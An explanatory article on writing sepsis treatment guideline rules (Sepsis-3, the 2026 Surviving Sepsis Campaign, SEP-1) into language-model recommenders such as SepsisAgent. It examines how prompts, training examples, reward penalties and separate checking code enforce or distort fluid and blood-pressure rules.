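# Writing clinical guideline rules into language models that recommend treatment, and how well the models follow them

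## Sepsis, its guidelines, and how a rule can reach a language model

A clinical practice guideline is a set of treatment recommendations from an expert panel, which grades each one by its strength and the certainty of the evidence behind it. Hospitals and researchers who want large language models to recommend treatments generally want the models to follow these guidelines. They therefore write guideline thresholds into a model's instructions, its training examples, the score used to train it, or ordinary program code that checks its answers.

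Writing a guideline rule into a language model can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. The model may break the rule, or it may follow a rule that departs from the guideline because somebody dropped an exception or shifted a threshold when converting the guideline's text into a form a computer can use. Measuring how often the model follows its rule does not detect the second kind of failure.

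Much of the work on this problem concerns sepsis, for practical reasons. Sepsis treatment depends on a few measurements that intensive care units record around the clock, large sets of those records are open to researchers, and software for recommending sepsis treatment existed before today's language models.

### What goes wrong in sepsis, and what doctors give for it

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection, meaning that the body's own reaction injures its tissues. There are roughly 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths from it each year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline for adults.

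Much of the early danger in sepsis comes from poor circulation. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure drops, and the organs receive too little blood (hypoperfusion). Clinicians cannot easily measure the flow to each organ, so they rely on indirect measures. One is mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Another is lactate, a product of metabolism that builds up in the blood when cells are short of oxygen. Singer and colleagues call lactate sensitive but nonspecific, and note that it also rises when cells burn sugar faster than usual or when the liver clears it slowly.

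Doctors restore circulation mainly with crystalloid fluid and vasopressors. Crystalloid fluid is water with dissolved salts, such as saline, and it refills the vessels when given into a vein. Vasopressors, usually norepinephrine, raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can deprive tissues of blood. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors customarily set a target MAP, traditionally above 65, then give fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for a 70 kg adult), and start vasopressors if the shock persists. The article adds that a single pressure target for everyone looks increasingly doubtful and that the balance between fluid and vasopressors is still disputed.

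### The Sepsis-3 definitions

A task force of 19 specialists developed the current definitions, known as Sepsis-3. It separated the definition, which describes the illness, from the clinical criteria that a hospital can measure, because no test detects a dysregulated response.

A patient has sepsis if they have a suspected or documented infection and their SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score has risen by 2 or more points. SOFA grades six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24. The starting score is assumed to be zero unless the patient is known to have had organ problems beforehand. An infected patient with a starting score of zero therefore has sepsis if they have a MAP of 68 (one point) and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, which indicates mildly impaired kidneys (one point). Among general hospital patients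 with suspected infection, those with a score of 2 or more have about a 10% risk of dying.

The circulation part of the score depends partly on treatment, which matters for software. A MAP below 70 scores one point, but two, three or four points depend on which drugs the patient is receiving and at what dose. A doctor who starts norepinephrine can raise the score of a patient who has not got worse. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that treatment affects this component, and say that SOFA is for characterising septic patients, not for managing them.

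Septic shock is a more lethal subset of sepsis, with hospital mortality above 40%. Patients meet the criteria when, despite adequate fluid, they need vasopressors to keep MAP at 65 mmHg or above and have a lactate above 2 mmol/L. The task force required both signs because together they identified a sicker group. In an international registry, adjusted mortality was 42.3% in patients with both signs, 30.1% in those with only low blood pressure needing vasopressors, and 25.7% in those with only raised lactate.

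Three details of this definition cause trouble for anyone writing it as code. The figure of 65 is the pressure that the drug has to maintain, so a patient whose MAP reads 72 on norepinephrine can still be in septic shock. The definition gives no number for "adequate" fluid, because the task force tried to specify it and found that it depends too heavily on the clinician, the monitoring equipment and the treatment target. Singer and colleagues also regarded septic shock as a category of epidemiological rather than clinical importance that should leave management unchanged, so a program that uses the definition to start and stop treatments is using it for something they did not intend.

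In October 2025 Ranzani, Singer and colleagues revised the SOFA score in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, keeping the six organ systems but changing several variables and thresholds. The old and new scores mostly identify the same patients as having sepsis, though *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* found that each identifies some patients at raised risk of death whom the other misses. The 2026 guideline keeps the Sepsis-3 definitions and adds that diagnosis should be based on an overall clinical assessment, which may vary with local resources.

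### The guideline and its two strengths of advice

That guideline comes from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a joint initiative of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) and its US-based counterpart, the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) (ESICM, *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released*, 2026). The campaign's guidelines date from the early 2000s (Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond, *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, 2026). The 2026 adult edition contains 129 statements, 46 of them new. A panel of 69 people from 23 countries voted on the statements, and a recommendation needed agreement from at least 80% of the eligible members who voted.

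The panel gives most of its advice in one of two strengths. A strong recommendation opens with "we recommend" and means that all or nearly all patients in the situation should get (or avoid) the treatment. A conditional recommendation opens with "we suggest" and means that the treatment suits most patients, but the right choice can change with the patient's values, the clinical circumstances or what the hospital has available. Prescott and colleagues conclude that conditional recommendations are "less likely to be suitable for rigid performance metrics or enforcement", which bears directly on software.

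The panel grades the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of its evidence, which it rates on a four-step scale from high to very low. Strong recommendations often lack strong evidence. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) lists a strong recommendation to give antibiotics immediately in septic shock, based on very low-certainty evidence, but only a conditional recommendation for balanced crystalloids over saline, based on moderate-certainty evidence. A programmer who chose mandatory rules by certainty of evidence would therefore get a different list from one who chose them by strength.

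Many recommendations also carry remarks that qualify them, and some statements have no grade. Good practice statements, for instance, cover necessary actions that the panel considers unequivocally beneficial but that nobody could sensibly test in a trial. "In our practice" statements report what panel members do where evidence is limited, and the panel says these are not guidance. If a language model is given the document as running text, its input mixes all of these together.

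### From the AI Clinician to SepsisAgent

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented the AI Clinician in 2018, an early program for choosing fluid and vasopressor doses step by step. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which choices lead to the highest score, rather than a language model. It learned from old hospital records because it could not be allowed to experiment on patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the program used data from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, divided into four-hour blocks. It assigned each block to one of 750 patient states and suggested a dose of fluid and norepinephrine for each state.

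The AI Clinician's designers rewarded it for patients' survival at 90 days, not for following a guideline or reaching a blood pressure target. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended this choice by arguing that tools which simply restore blood pressure repeat what clinicians have attempted for decades under the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, and don't establish which treatments each patient needs or in what amounts. They conceded that the system's four-hour time steps were coarse, a compromise between the data available and the need to follow sudden changes, and said that it was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

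Raghu and colleagues had already applied reinforcement learning to the same two treatments in 2017. They combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible treatments at each step, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*.

SepsisAgent, the running example below, keeps the four-hour steps and a grid of 25 treatments, but has a language model choose the treatment and adds guideline rules. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. They used 20,092 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. All the stays met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the data cover the period from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. Each stay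 is an episode made up of decision steps four hours apart, with slightly under twelve steps on average.

At each step the model receives the patient's condition, drawn from 42 variables such as MAP, lactate and urine output, and picks one cell of a 5 by 5 grid that combines five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor (none, low, medium, high and very high). The levels come from percentiles of the doses that doctors gave in the records. "Medium" fluid therefore has no fixed relation to a patient's weight, which makes it hard to match to guideline doses, which are in millilitres per kilogram.

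Before prescribing, SepsisAgent can test treatments on what Wu and colleagues call a world model, a separate and much smaller neural network that learned from the records how patients' measurements tend to change after a given treatment. The language model proposes up to three options at a time, reads the blood pressure, lactate and other values predicted for four hours later, and then either asks for another simulation or prescribes. During training, the language model also practices on simulated patients, with the world model simulating whole courses of treatment.

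Wu and colleagues tested SepsisAgent and a range of other systems on 725 episodes drawn at random from stays they had kept out of training. The work was retrospective, so the patients had already received the treatments their doctors chose, and the model's recommendations did not affect their care.

### Four routes for a rule

Suppose a hospital wants a system to follow this rule: if MAP stays below 65 after adequate fluid, the recommendation must include a vasopressor. The trigger is the condition that makes the rule apply, here low pressure after fluid. An exception is any stated circumstance in which the trigger is met but the rule need not be followed. If the hospital treats the rule as a hard constraint, the system must never break it, whatever the reason. How reliably the system meets that requirement depends on where the rule is placed.

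The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. SepsisAgent's prompt lists a few sepsis protocols under a heading that requires strict adherence, and one of them has the word "mandatory" in capitals. Firm wording may make violations rare, but even a "hard" rule in a prompt cannot exclude them, because a language model generates its answer piece by piece from probabilities that depend on all the text before it, including the blood results and the other instructions. Still, a clinician can read the rule and change it in a minute, and the rule can use a word like "adequate" that no program could evaluate.

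A builder can instead fine-tune the model, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour, and put the rule into those examples. The first stage of SepsisAgent's training used about 100,000 examples. To make them, Wu and colleagues gave a larger model, GPT-4.1, the patient's data, a set of guideline rules and the dose the doctor had actually chosen, and had it write out clinical reasoning that ended in that dose. With this method, a "hard" rule is at most one that no training example breaks. Even this takes deliberate filtering, because where a doctor departed from the guideline, an example built to end in the doctor's choice teaches the departure. Even if every example followed the rule, the model would still have to extrapolate to patients unlike any in the set.

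Reinforcement learning offers a third place for a rule, the reward. In SepsisAgent's last training stage, the model gains 15 points if a simulated patient survives and loses 15 if the patient dies, with smaller adjustments along the way for changes in SOFA and lactate. It loses 10 points for violating the guideline rules. Survival is therefore worth 30 points more than death, so a violation increases the expected reward whenever it raises the simulated chance of survival by more than 33⅓ percentage points (30 × ⅓ = 10), leaving aside the small adjustments and the rescaling Wu and colleagues apply afterwards. By the definition above, this makes the rule a preference, since other considerations can outweigh it. A larger penalty would mean that fewer violations increase the reward, but it would not guarantee compliance, because the reward only shapes the model's tendencies during training and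 is absent when the model treats its next patient.

Another drawback of a penalty is that it requires a program that can recognise a violation, so somebody has to decide beforehand what "adequate fluid" means in numbers. A builder who uses prompts or examples can put that decision off.

Separate code requires the same decision, and it is the only method that can strictly enforce a "never" rule. This code, called a rule executor, is an ordinary program that applies guideline logic to structured patient data without calling a language model. It can run after the model to reject a recommendation that breaks the rule, send it back or alert a clinician, or it can run before the model to remove forbidden treatments from the options. The AI Clinician had a restriction of the second kind, although it came from past practice and not from a guideline. Komorowski and colleagues limited the program's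 choices to treatments that doctors had given relatively often. SepsisAgent relies on the prompt, the examples and the reward. Wu and colleagues score its adherence afterwards and describe no check that would stop a prescription.

Every recommendation released is guaranteed to satisfy the rule as written if all recommendations pass through the check in a form the program can read and the code has no errors. The rule itself may still not match the guideline.

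It also holds only for the data the program receives. In SepsisAgent's records, MAP is an average over four hours. A patient who spends two hours at 80 and the next two at 52 has an average of 66, so a check set at 65 would allow a recommendation without vasopressors. When a lactate result is missing, Wu and colleagues carry the last one forward, or use the median of the training patients if there has never been one. In the second case, a checker using those records would apply its lactate threshold to a value derived from other patients.

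## Deciding which recommendations can be made mandatory

Before writing a threshold into a prompt or a checking program, someone has to decide whether the recommendation behind it can apply without exceptions. The guideline's two strengths of recommendation help with this decision but don't settle it, because even a strong recommendation leaves room for the rare patient it doesn't suit, whereas a hard constraint covers everyone. The decision also depends on the recommendation's wording, the remarks that accompany it, and the alternatives left to the patient.

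### Fluid, blood pressure and starches in the 2026 guideline

For adults with sepsis-induced hypoperfusion or septic shock, the panel suggests at least 30 mL/kg of crystalloid in the first three hours. This is a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. The panel adds that clinicians should consider the individual patient and the context when choosing the volume, and reassess often to avoid giving too little or too much. They should calculate the dose from actual body weight, or from adjusted or ideal weight if the patient's body mass index is above 30. In the guideline's dosing table, a person who weighs 100 kg gets 3.0 litres if they are 1.9 m tall and 2.1 litres if they are 1.5 m tall. A program that multiplied actual weight by 30 would give the shorter patient 0.9 litres too much.

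The panel knew of no prospective study that compared different initial volumes in sepsis, so the 30 mL/kg figure rests on observational research. ESICM, which co-sponsors the campaign, suggests "up to" 30 mL/kg in its own 2025 guideline, rather than "at least" 30 mL/kg. A program that treated both recommendations as hard constraints would permit only a dose of exactly 30 mL/kg, which neither panel intended. Prescott and colleagues defend "at least" by arguing that most patients with low blood pressure and hypoperfusion benefit from 30 mL/kg or more, and that harm generally appears at far larger volumes, such as above 50 mL/kg.

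The blood pressure recommendation is firmer. For adults with septic shock, the panel recommends an initial mean arterial pressure (MAP) target of 65 mmHg over higher targets, a strong recommendation based on moderate-certainty evidence. In the main trial behind it, doctors aimed for either 65–70 or 80–85 mmHg. Mortality did not differ, and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) was more common with the higher target. But among patients with chronic high blood pressure, the higher target reduced the need for dialysis or similar treatment by 10.5 percentage points, so a doctor might reasonably aim higher for at least these patients.

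The recommendation compares a MAP target of 65 with higher targets, so it most directly addresses the mistake of giving too much vasopressor. A rule that requires a vasopressor whenever MAP is below 65 would never catch that mistake. It would also be stricter than the guideline at the lower end. According to a remark added in 2026, nobody can hold MAP at exactly 65, and clinicians should use a reasonable range, for example within 5 mmHg, which would include a patient with a MAP of 62.

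For patients aged 65 or over, the panel now suggests an initial range of 60 to 65 rather than a higher one (conditional, low certainty). In a trial analysing 2,463 older patients, 41.0% died within 90 days with the lower target and 43.8% with usual care, a difference that chance could explain. Rules built on the 2021 edition lack this lower range for older patients, which applies to many people. In ARISE FLUIDS, a 2026 trial described below, the median age was 68 in one group and 69 in the other, so more than half of the patients were old enough for the lower range. The ages come from Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive-care trials.

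The example rule from the previous section (if MAP stays below 65 after adequate fluid, the recommendation must include a vasopressor) combines the pressure target with separate advice about the order of treatments. SCCM advises giving fluid first, then vasopressors if low pressure persists, but lists this advice as conditional, with very low-certainty evidence. A remark allows clinicians to give both at once in unstable shock, which they should identify by physical examination, from signs such as mottled skin or an ashen appearance. A program that receives only laboratory results and monitor readings cannot detect those signs.

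The recommendation against starches is much easier to make mandatory. Starches are synthetic fluids for expanding blood volume, and the panel strongly recommends against using them for resuscitation in sepsis, with high-certainty evidence and no remarks. A program can recognise a starch by name without estimating anything about the patient. If starches are forbidden, the doctor still has a good alternative, since the panel strongly recommends crystalloids as the first choice. The program's list of banned products has to be exact, though, because the recommendation against gelatin, another fluid with the same purpose, is only conditional.

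A starch ban would not affect SepsisAgent, which chooses how much fluid to give but not which kind. A dosing system most needs rules about amounts and timing, and the guideline is much less categorical about those.

### What the fluid trials tested

Much of the doubt about fixed fluid volumes comes from three randomised trials: CLASSIC (2022), CLOVERS (2023) and ARISE FLUIDS (2026). Each compared giving less fluid with giving more, in patients who had already received at least a litre.

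| Trial | Patients | Median fluid before joining | Median fluid afterwards (less vs more) | Main result (less vs more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,554 in 31 European intensive care units | about 3 L | 1.8 vs 3.8 L during the intensive-care stay, excluding fluid given with drugs or nutrition | 42.3% vs 42.1% died by day 90 |
| CLOVERS | 1,563 at 60 US centres | about 2 L | 0.5 vs 2.3 L in six hours | 13.9% vs 14.9% died before discharge home by day 90 |
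| ARISE FLUIDS | 1,000 at 51 sites, nearly all in Australia and New Zealand | 1.5 L | 0.5 vs 1.5 L in six hours | median of 76 vs 76 days alive and out of hospital by day 90 |

CLASSIC tested fluid restriction late in treatment, so it provides little evidence about the first hours in an emergency department, as Critical Care Reviews points out. Doctors in the restrictive group could give extra fluid only for specified signs of severe circulatory problems, such as a lactate of at least 4 mmol/L or a MAP below 50 mmHg.

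CLOVERS came closer to testing the disputed decision. Its patients still had low blood pressure after one to three litres of fluid, or were already on a vasopressor, and doctors then either gave more fluid or turned to vasopressors earlier. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping after 1,563 of a planned 2,320 patients because a clear result had become unlikely. Critical Care Reviews gives a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths with less fluid to 2.6 points more, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

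ARISE FLUIDS, the newest of the three trials, was published after the guideline. In one group, doctors stopped giving fluid and started vasopressors immediately if low blood pressure or hypoperfusion persisted. In the other, they gave more fluid first, with a recommended total of 30 mL/kg within three hours of arrival unless contraindicated. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) found no difference in days alive and out of hospital, with a confidence interval of 2.7 days either way (*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*). Pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, occurred in 0.6% of the vasopressor group and 5.0% of the fluids group. However, the doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have looked harder for oedema after giving more fluid.

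However, by day 90, 16.4% of the vasopressor group had died, compared with 14.4% of the fluids group, a difference that chance could easily produce in a trial of this size. Clinicians who commented on the paper for a McMaster University site disagreed with each other. An infectious disease specialist thought the debate could now end, while an intensive care specialist thought that early fluid might still offer a substantially better chance of survival and that a larger trial would be needed to show otherwise.

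None of the trials compared 30 mL/kg with a much smaller volume from the start, so they don't show that the first two litres are unnecessary. A typical CLOVERS patient had already received roughly the 30 mL/kg dose for a 70 kg adult before joining, and even the low-fluid group in ARISE FLUIDS typically had about two litres in all by six hours after joining. The trials do show that doctors can take two quite different courses after the first litre or two with similar results. A hard rule of 30 mL/kg in three hours would forbid one of those courses for many patients.

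### SEP-1, a fluid requirement with a way out

The United States has some experience of requiring fluids for sepsis. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the largest public health insurance programmes, assesses hospitals using a quality measure called SEP-1. It covers adults with septic shock or "severe sepsis", an older term for sepsis with organ dysfunction. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0500* lists the steps that SEP-1 assesses: measuring lactate, taking blood cultures, giving broad-spectrum antibiotics, giving fluid and vasopressors, reassessing the patient's circulation, and measuring lactate again. Results now affect how much hospitals are paid, because CMS includes SEP-1 in its Value-Based Purchasing Program, as the Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) notice indicates.

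The fluid standard is 30 mL/kg. After complaints from doctors, CMS added an exception from January 2022 that allows a smaller volume with a documented reason, according to ICD10monitor's *Important Update*. Patients could already refuse the fluid, which took them out of the measure. Under guidance from the Quality Reporting Center (2024), the prescriber has to order a specific smaller volume, such as 1,500 mL or 25 mL/kg, and record both the volume and the reason in a single note or order. Acceptable reasons include concern about fluid overload, heart failure, kidney failure, and blood pressure that responded to a smaller volume, but doctors can also give reasons that aren't listed.

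SEP-1 therefore requires either 30 mL/kg or a recorded explanation. A software builder could copy this rule, but a doctor who writes "heart failure" in a patient's record takes responsibility for it, whereas a language model can easily generate a fluent reason for any dose. The exception would restrain a model only if a clinician has to confirm the reason or a program can check it against the record.

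SEP-1's effect on patients is harder to measure, because a national requirement leaves few similar hospitals without it for comparison. There is better evidence on sepsis programmes in general. Prescott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 50 observational studies in which hospital improvement programmes were associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 0.66). They also cite SCREEN, a randomised trial with 60,055 patients, in which electronic alerts, staff training and feedback reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by about 15% in relative terms. A smaller trial tested a set of treatments for the first hour in 872 emergency patients. Patients received antibiotics 73 minutes earlier, but the results were too uncertain to show whether the treatments affected mortality.

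These programmes changed many things at once, so their results can't be credited to a fixed dose of fluid. The alerts in SCREEN also only prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient, and left the treatment to them. This evidence supports a system that makes sure somebody considers giving fluid, but only weakly supports one that never recommends less than 30 mL/kg.

### How clinicians read "must", "should" and "may"

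A guideline's own verbs only partly settle which rules can be made mandatory. People who work in health services largely agree that "must" means close to full obligation, and they read "may" as much weaker. Their readings of "should" and similar terms vary widely and overlap.

Graded recommendations show a similar pattern. *Evidence-informed language* (Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries. When a treatment was strongly recommended, 87.3% said they would give it to all eligible patients. When the recommendation was weak (the older name for conditional), 8.6% would treat all eligible patients, 47.2% would treat selected patients, and 44.1% would only consider the treatment. On average, respondents said they would treat 88 of 100 eligible patients under the strong recommendation and 46 under the weak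 one, and their answers varied far more for the weak one.

Survey respondents were much more likely to turn weak advice against a treatment into a ban than to turn weak advice in favour of one into a duty. Given a weak recommendation against a treatment, 40.4% would withhold it from every eligible patient. A programmer who reads "we suggest against using gelatin" could easily turn it into a ban too.

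Guidelines rarely use "must", which limits its value as a marker of mandatory recommendations. *Flying blind?* reviewed recommendations for monitoring chronic diseases, including 103 from NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England. Of these, 89 were "should", 14 were "consider" and none was "must". *More Guidelines than states* sorted US guidance on lead poisoning for use in decision-support software. It started with the categories "must", "should" and "consider", but found so few "musts" that it merged them with "should". Merging them was reasonable for comparing guidelines, but in a system with hard constraints it would erase the distinction between "must" and "should", which is the one that matters most there.

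The Saudi ADHD Society's *Strength of Recommendations* generally reserves "must" for legal duties, but occasionally uses it where ignoring the advice could be extremely serious or life-threatening. The second criterion would allow "must" for much of sepsis care, including treatments whose correct dose is unknown, because it depends on how dangerous it would be to leave a patient untreated, not on how certain anyone is about the treatment.

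A hard constraint in a program needs a better justification than the word "must" in a guideline, because doctors can make exceptions to a "must" and guideline authors may later weaken it. According to *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines*, a doctor can depart from a "must" statement when the individual case justifies it, as long as the doctor documents why. The article also describes a guideline on sudden hearing loss that had strongly required 250 mg of intravenous prednisolone, a steroid, on three successive days. Its authors lowered this to "should" after reassessing the literature. A doctor reading the original would have known that exceptions were possible, but a program that blocked every other treatment would not have allowed any.

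### The argument over mandatory rules

One argument for mandatory rules is that a rule in code gives the same result each time for the same patient data, while a language model may not. But this doesn't guarantee consistent treatment, because the data may be entered incorrectly. *Personalized fluid resuscitation may reduce mortality in septic shock*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, notes that emergency and intensive care staff are unreliable at estimating patients' weight. If a nurse enters 85 kg for a patient who weighs 70 kg, a rule of 30 mL/kg requires 450 mL too much fluid, and the system's log still records full compliance.

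Auditing has a similar limit. A hospital can count how often its system broke a hard rule, but it can't count failures to follow a request to "use judgement". Once the count affects money, staff have a reason to focus on the count itself. *SEP-1 Is Changing… Are You Prepared for What’s Ahead in 2026?* (2026), a webinar notice from the Missouri Rural Health Information Center, says that many health systems approach sepsis through a "compliance-first lens", which it says can lengthen stays and frustrate clinicians. It offers no data. A developer who trains a model to maximise an adherence rate creates the same incentive more directly.

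Preventing omissions is a better reason for rules, because busy people forget things, and forgetting antibiotics in septic shock can kill. A system can prevent omissions without dictating details such as the dose. It can require every recommendation for a patient in shock to address antibiotics, fluid and blood pressure, and send back any that leaves one out. This requirement could apply without exception at little risk to the patient.

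Critics of mandatory rules argue mainly that patients differ. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient*, a review about people whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly, objects that a standard bolus makes no allowance for conditions that already overload the body with fluid. A rule could include an exception for heart failure, but the exception might do harm. Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective study of emergency patients in which those who failed to receive 30 mL/kg within three hours were more likely to die, including those with heart failure or end-stage kidney disease. If that association is causal, the exception would lead to more deaths. The association may well not be causal, since doctors might have given less fluid to patients who were already more likely to die. At present nobody can write either the rule or its exception with much confidence, which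 is a good reason to leave the decision with a clinician.

The other main objection is that doctors feel bound by recommendations even when the evidence behind them is poor. The *Concise Guidelines of the European Cardiac Arrhythmias Society* argue that this already happens, and that courts treat guidelines as the final word. Software could make this worse, because a clinician who sees "rule violated" on a screen doesn't see the recommendation's grade or the remarks that accompany it.

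It makes sense to accept uncertain evidence for a rule that clinicians can override, and to require much stronger evidence for a rule that they can't. Requiring high-certainty evidence for every rule would be too strict. It would reduce immediate antibiotics in septic shock to optional advice, probably permanently, because the 2026 panel doubts that anyone could run the large trials needed to improve the evidence.

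### A test for sorting recommendations

A recommendation can become a prohibition if it meets four conditions. First, the panel has made a strong recommendation against the action, supported by high-certainty evidence. Second, a program can detect a breach from the data it receives. Third, no patient within the recommendation's scope plausibly needs the forbidden action. Fourth, obeying the rule leaves an acceptable treatment available. The recommendation against starches meets all four conditions.

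Strong recommendations that can't be made mandatory become defaults, which the system follows unless a listed exception applies or a clinician gives a reason not to. The MAP target of 65 mmHg is one such default, with its 5 mmHg range, the lower range for older patients, and room for a doctor to aim higher in someone with chronic high blood pressure. Immediate antibiotics in septic shock are another. The example rule about vasopressors can be a default at most, because it combines a strong recommendation about the target with a conditional one about the order of treatment.

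The system presents conditional recommendations as advice, together with their remarks, and never enforces them. By this test, 30 mL/kg of fluid is advice. A US hospital may still want to make it a default because SEP-1 affects its income. If so, it should record that reason beside the rule, so that whoever revises the system later doesn't mistake a payment requirement for a medical finding.

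## Turning guideline text into an exact rule

Once a hospital has chosen a recommendation to enforce, somebody has to rewrite it precisely enough that a program, or a person grading a model's answers, can tell whether a treatment satisfies it. Guideline panels write for doctors, who fill in what the text leaves open. A program can't do that, so the rule's writer fills the gaps in advance, sometimes without noticing them.

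### What a rule has to settle

A complete rule has seven parts: a trigger, an action, an amount, a time limit (when it starts and how long it runs), a source for each measurement, any exceptions, and an instruction for missing data. The table compares the guideline's early fluid recommendation, as SCCM publishes it, with SepsisAgent's version.

| Part | 2026 guideline | SepsisAgent |
|---|---|---|
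| Trigger | sepsis-induced hypoperfusion or septic shock | "signs of hypoperfusion" |
| Action | intravenous crystalloid | intravenous fluid |
| Amount | at least 30 mL/kg | at least the "low" level |
| Clock | first 3 hours | first 3 hours after admission |
| Data source | not specified | four-hour totals and averages from hospital records |
| Exceptions | none listed, but clinicians should consider the individual patient | none |
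| Missing data | not specified | last known value, or the median of the training patients |

Neither version defines hypoperfusion in numbers. The example prompt in Wu and colleagues' paper describes a 76-year-old man with a MAP of 69.8, a lactate of 2.6 mmol/L and 600 mL of urine in four hours. His raised lactate suggests hypoperfusion, but his good urine output suggests that his kidneys are getting enough blood. The fluid rule applies to him if a programmer defines hypoperfusion as "MAP below 65 or lactate above 2", but not if the programmer writes "and" instead of "or".

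### How much fluid is "low"?

The guideline dose of 30 mL/kg is 2,100 mL for a 70 kg adult. SepsisAgent's prompt instead specifies "at least LOW-level" fluid. Wu and colleagues give the unit (mL per four hours) and report using percentiles, but they don't publish the cut-offs for their levels, so readers can't work out how many millilitres "low" means.

The AI Clinician is the best available guide to SepsisAgent's dose levels, because Wu and colleagues modelled their data processing on it. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) divided non-zero four-hour fluid doses into four levels: 1–50 mL, 50–180 mL, 180–530 mL and more than 530 mL. If SepsisAgent's levels are similar, the model can satisfy a rule marked "MANDATORY" by giving a 70 kg patient 50 mL, about 2% of the guideline dose.

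The lowest level is so small because the levels divide the non-zero doses in the records into quarters, and most four-hour blocks of an intensive-care stay come after the initial resuscitation, when a patient may be getting only a slow background drip.

Requiring a higher level wouldn't fix the rule, because the AI Clinician's top level starts just above 530 mL, a quarter of the 2,100 mL guideline dose. The AI Clinician converted each level to a dose by taking the median of the recorded doses in that level. For the top level, the median was 946 mL, so it could not recommend the full guideline dose in a single step.

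The meaning of a level also varies between projects. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) applied the AI Clinician's procedure to a different selection of MIMIC records, and its lowest level ran up to 20 mL per hour, or 80 mL over four hours. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) used round numbers that fit common fluid doses, so "low" means 250 mL to just under 500 mL. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* reprints the AI Clinician's cut-offs as mL per hour instead of mL per four hours, which would make every level four times too large if someone used them as printed.

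Even an amount in millilitres needs a definition. SepsisAgent's records use "total effective volume", which weights each fluid by how much it expands blood volume. By this measure, 100 mL of concentrated (25%) albumin counts as 500 mL, 50 mL of 8.4% sodium bicarbonate counts as 333 mL, and plasma and platelets count double. The guideline's 30 mL/kg refers to crystalloid alone. A checker that compared effective volume with the guideline dose could overstate the fluid a patient received by a litre.

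The three-hour window also starts at a different point. In the guideline rules that Wu and colleagues worked from, which they list beside their adherence measure, it starts when resuscitation begins. In the prompt it starts at admission, which for SepsisAgent means admission to intensive care. Resuscitation often begins earlier, in the emergency department. The 2026 panel suggests getting patients who need intensive care there within six hours, so a patient can arrive on schedule after the guideline's three hours are over. The prompt's rule also doesn't cover a patient who develops sepsis 30 hours into an intensive-care stay, because its window closed 27 hours earlier.

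SepsisAgent decides once every four hours, so a three-hour limit covers only its first decision. That decision sets the dose for the next four hours, so fluid given in the fourth hour, after the limit, still satisfies the rule. The printed prompt for the first decision lists no earlier treatment, so the model can't tell whether the patient has already had two litres of fluid in the emergency department.

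The rule conflicts with one of Wu and colleagues' own safety measures. They class a recommendation as "extreme underdosing" if the patient's MAP is below 55 and the treatment includes no vasopressor and no more than "low" fluid. Suppose a patient arrives with a MAP of 52 and no previous fluid, and the model recommends low fluid and no vasopressor. The recommendation satisfies the mandatory fluid rule and doesn't break the vasopressor rule, which applies only after fluid, but it still counts as extreme underdosing.

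The wording became stronger even though the required amount shrank. The panel only suggests the 30 mL/kg dose. UMEM Educational Pearls, a series of teaching notes from the University of Maryland, lists that suggestion among the advice that stayed the same in 2026, so it was no stronger in the 2021 edition that Wu and colleagues used. Their list of guideline rules keeps the 30 mL/kg but changes "suggest" to "should be given", and the prompt makes the fluid "MANDATORY". In practice SepsisAgent's rule requires almost nothing, but someone who checked only the strength of the wording would conclude that it was too strict.

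### Which body weight?

A programmer who kept the 30 mL/kg figure would still have to decide which body weight to multiply it by for patients with a body mass index (BMI) above 30, because a remark in the guideline allows either "adjusted or ideal body weight" for them.

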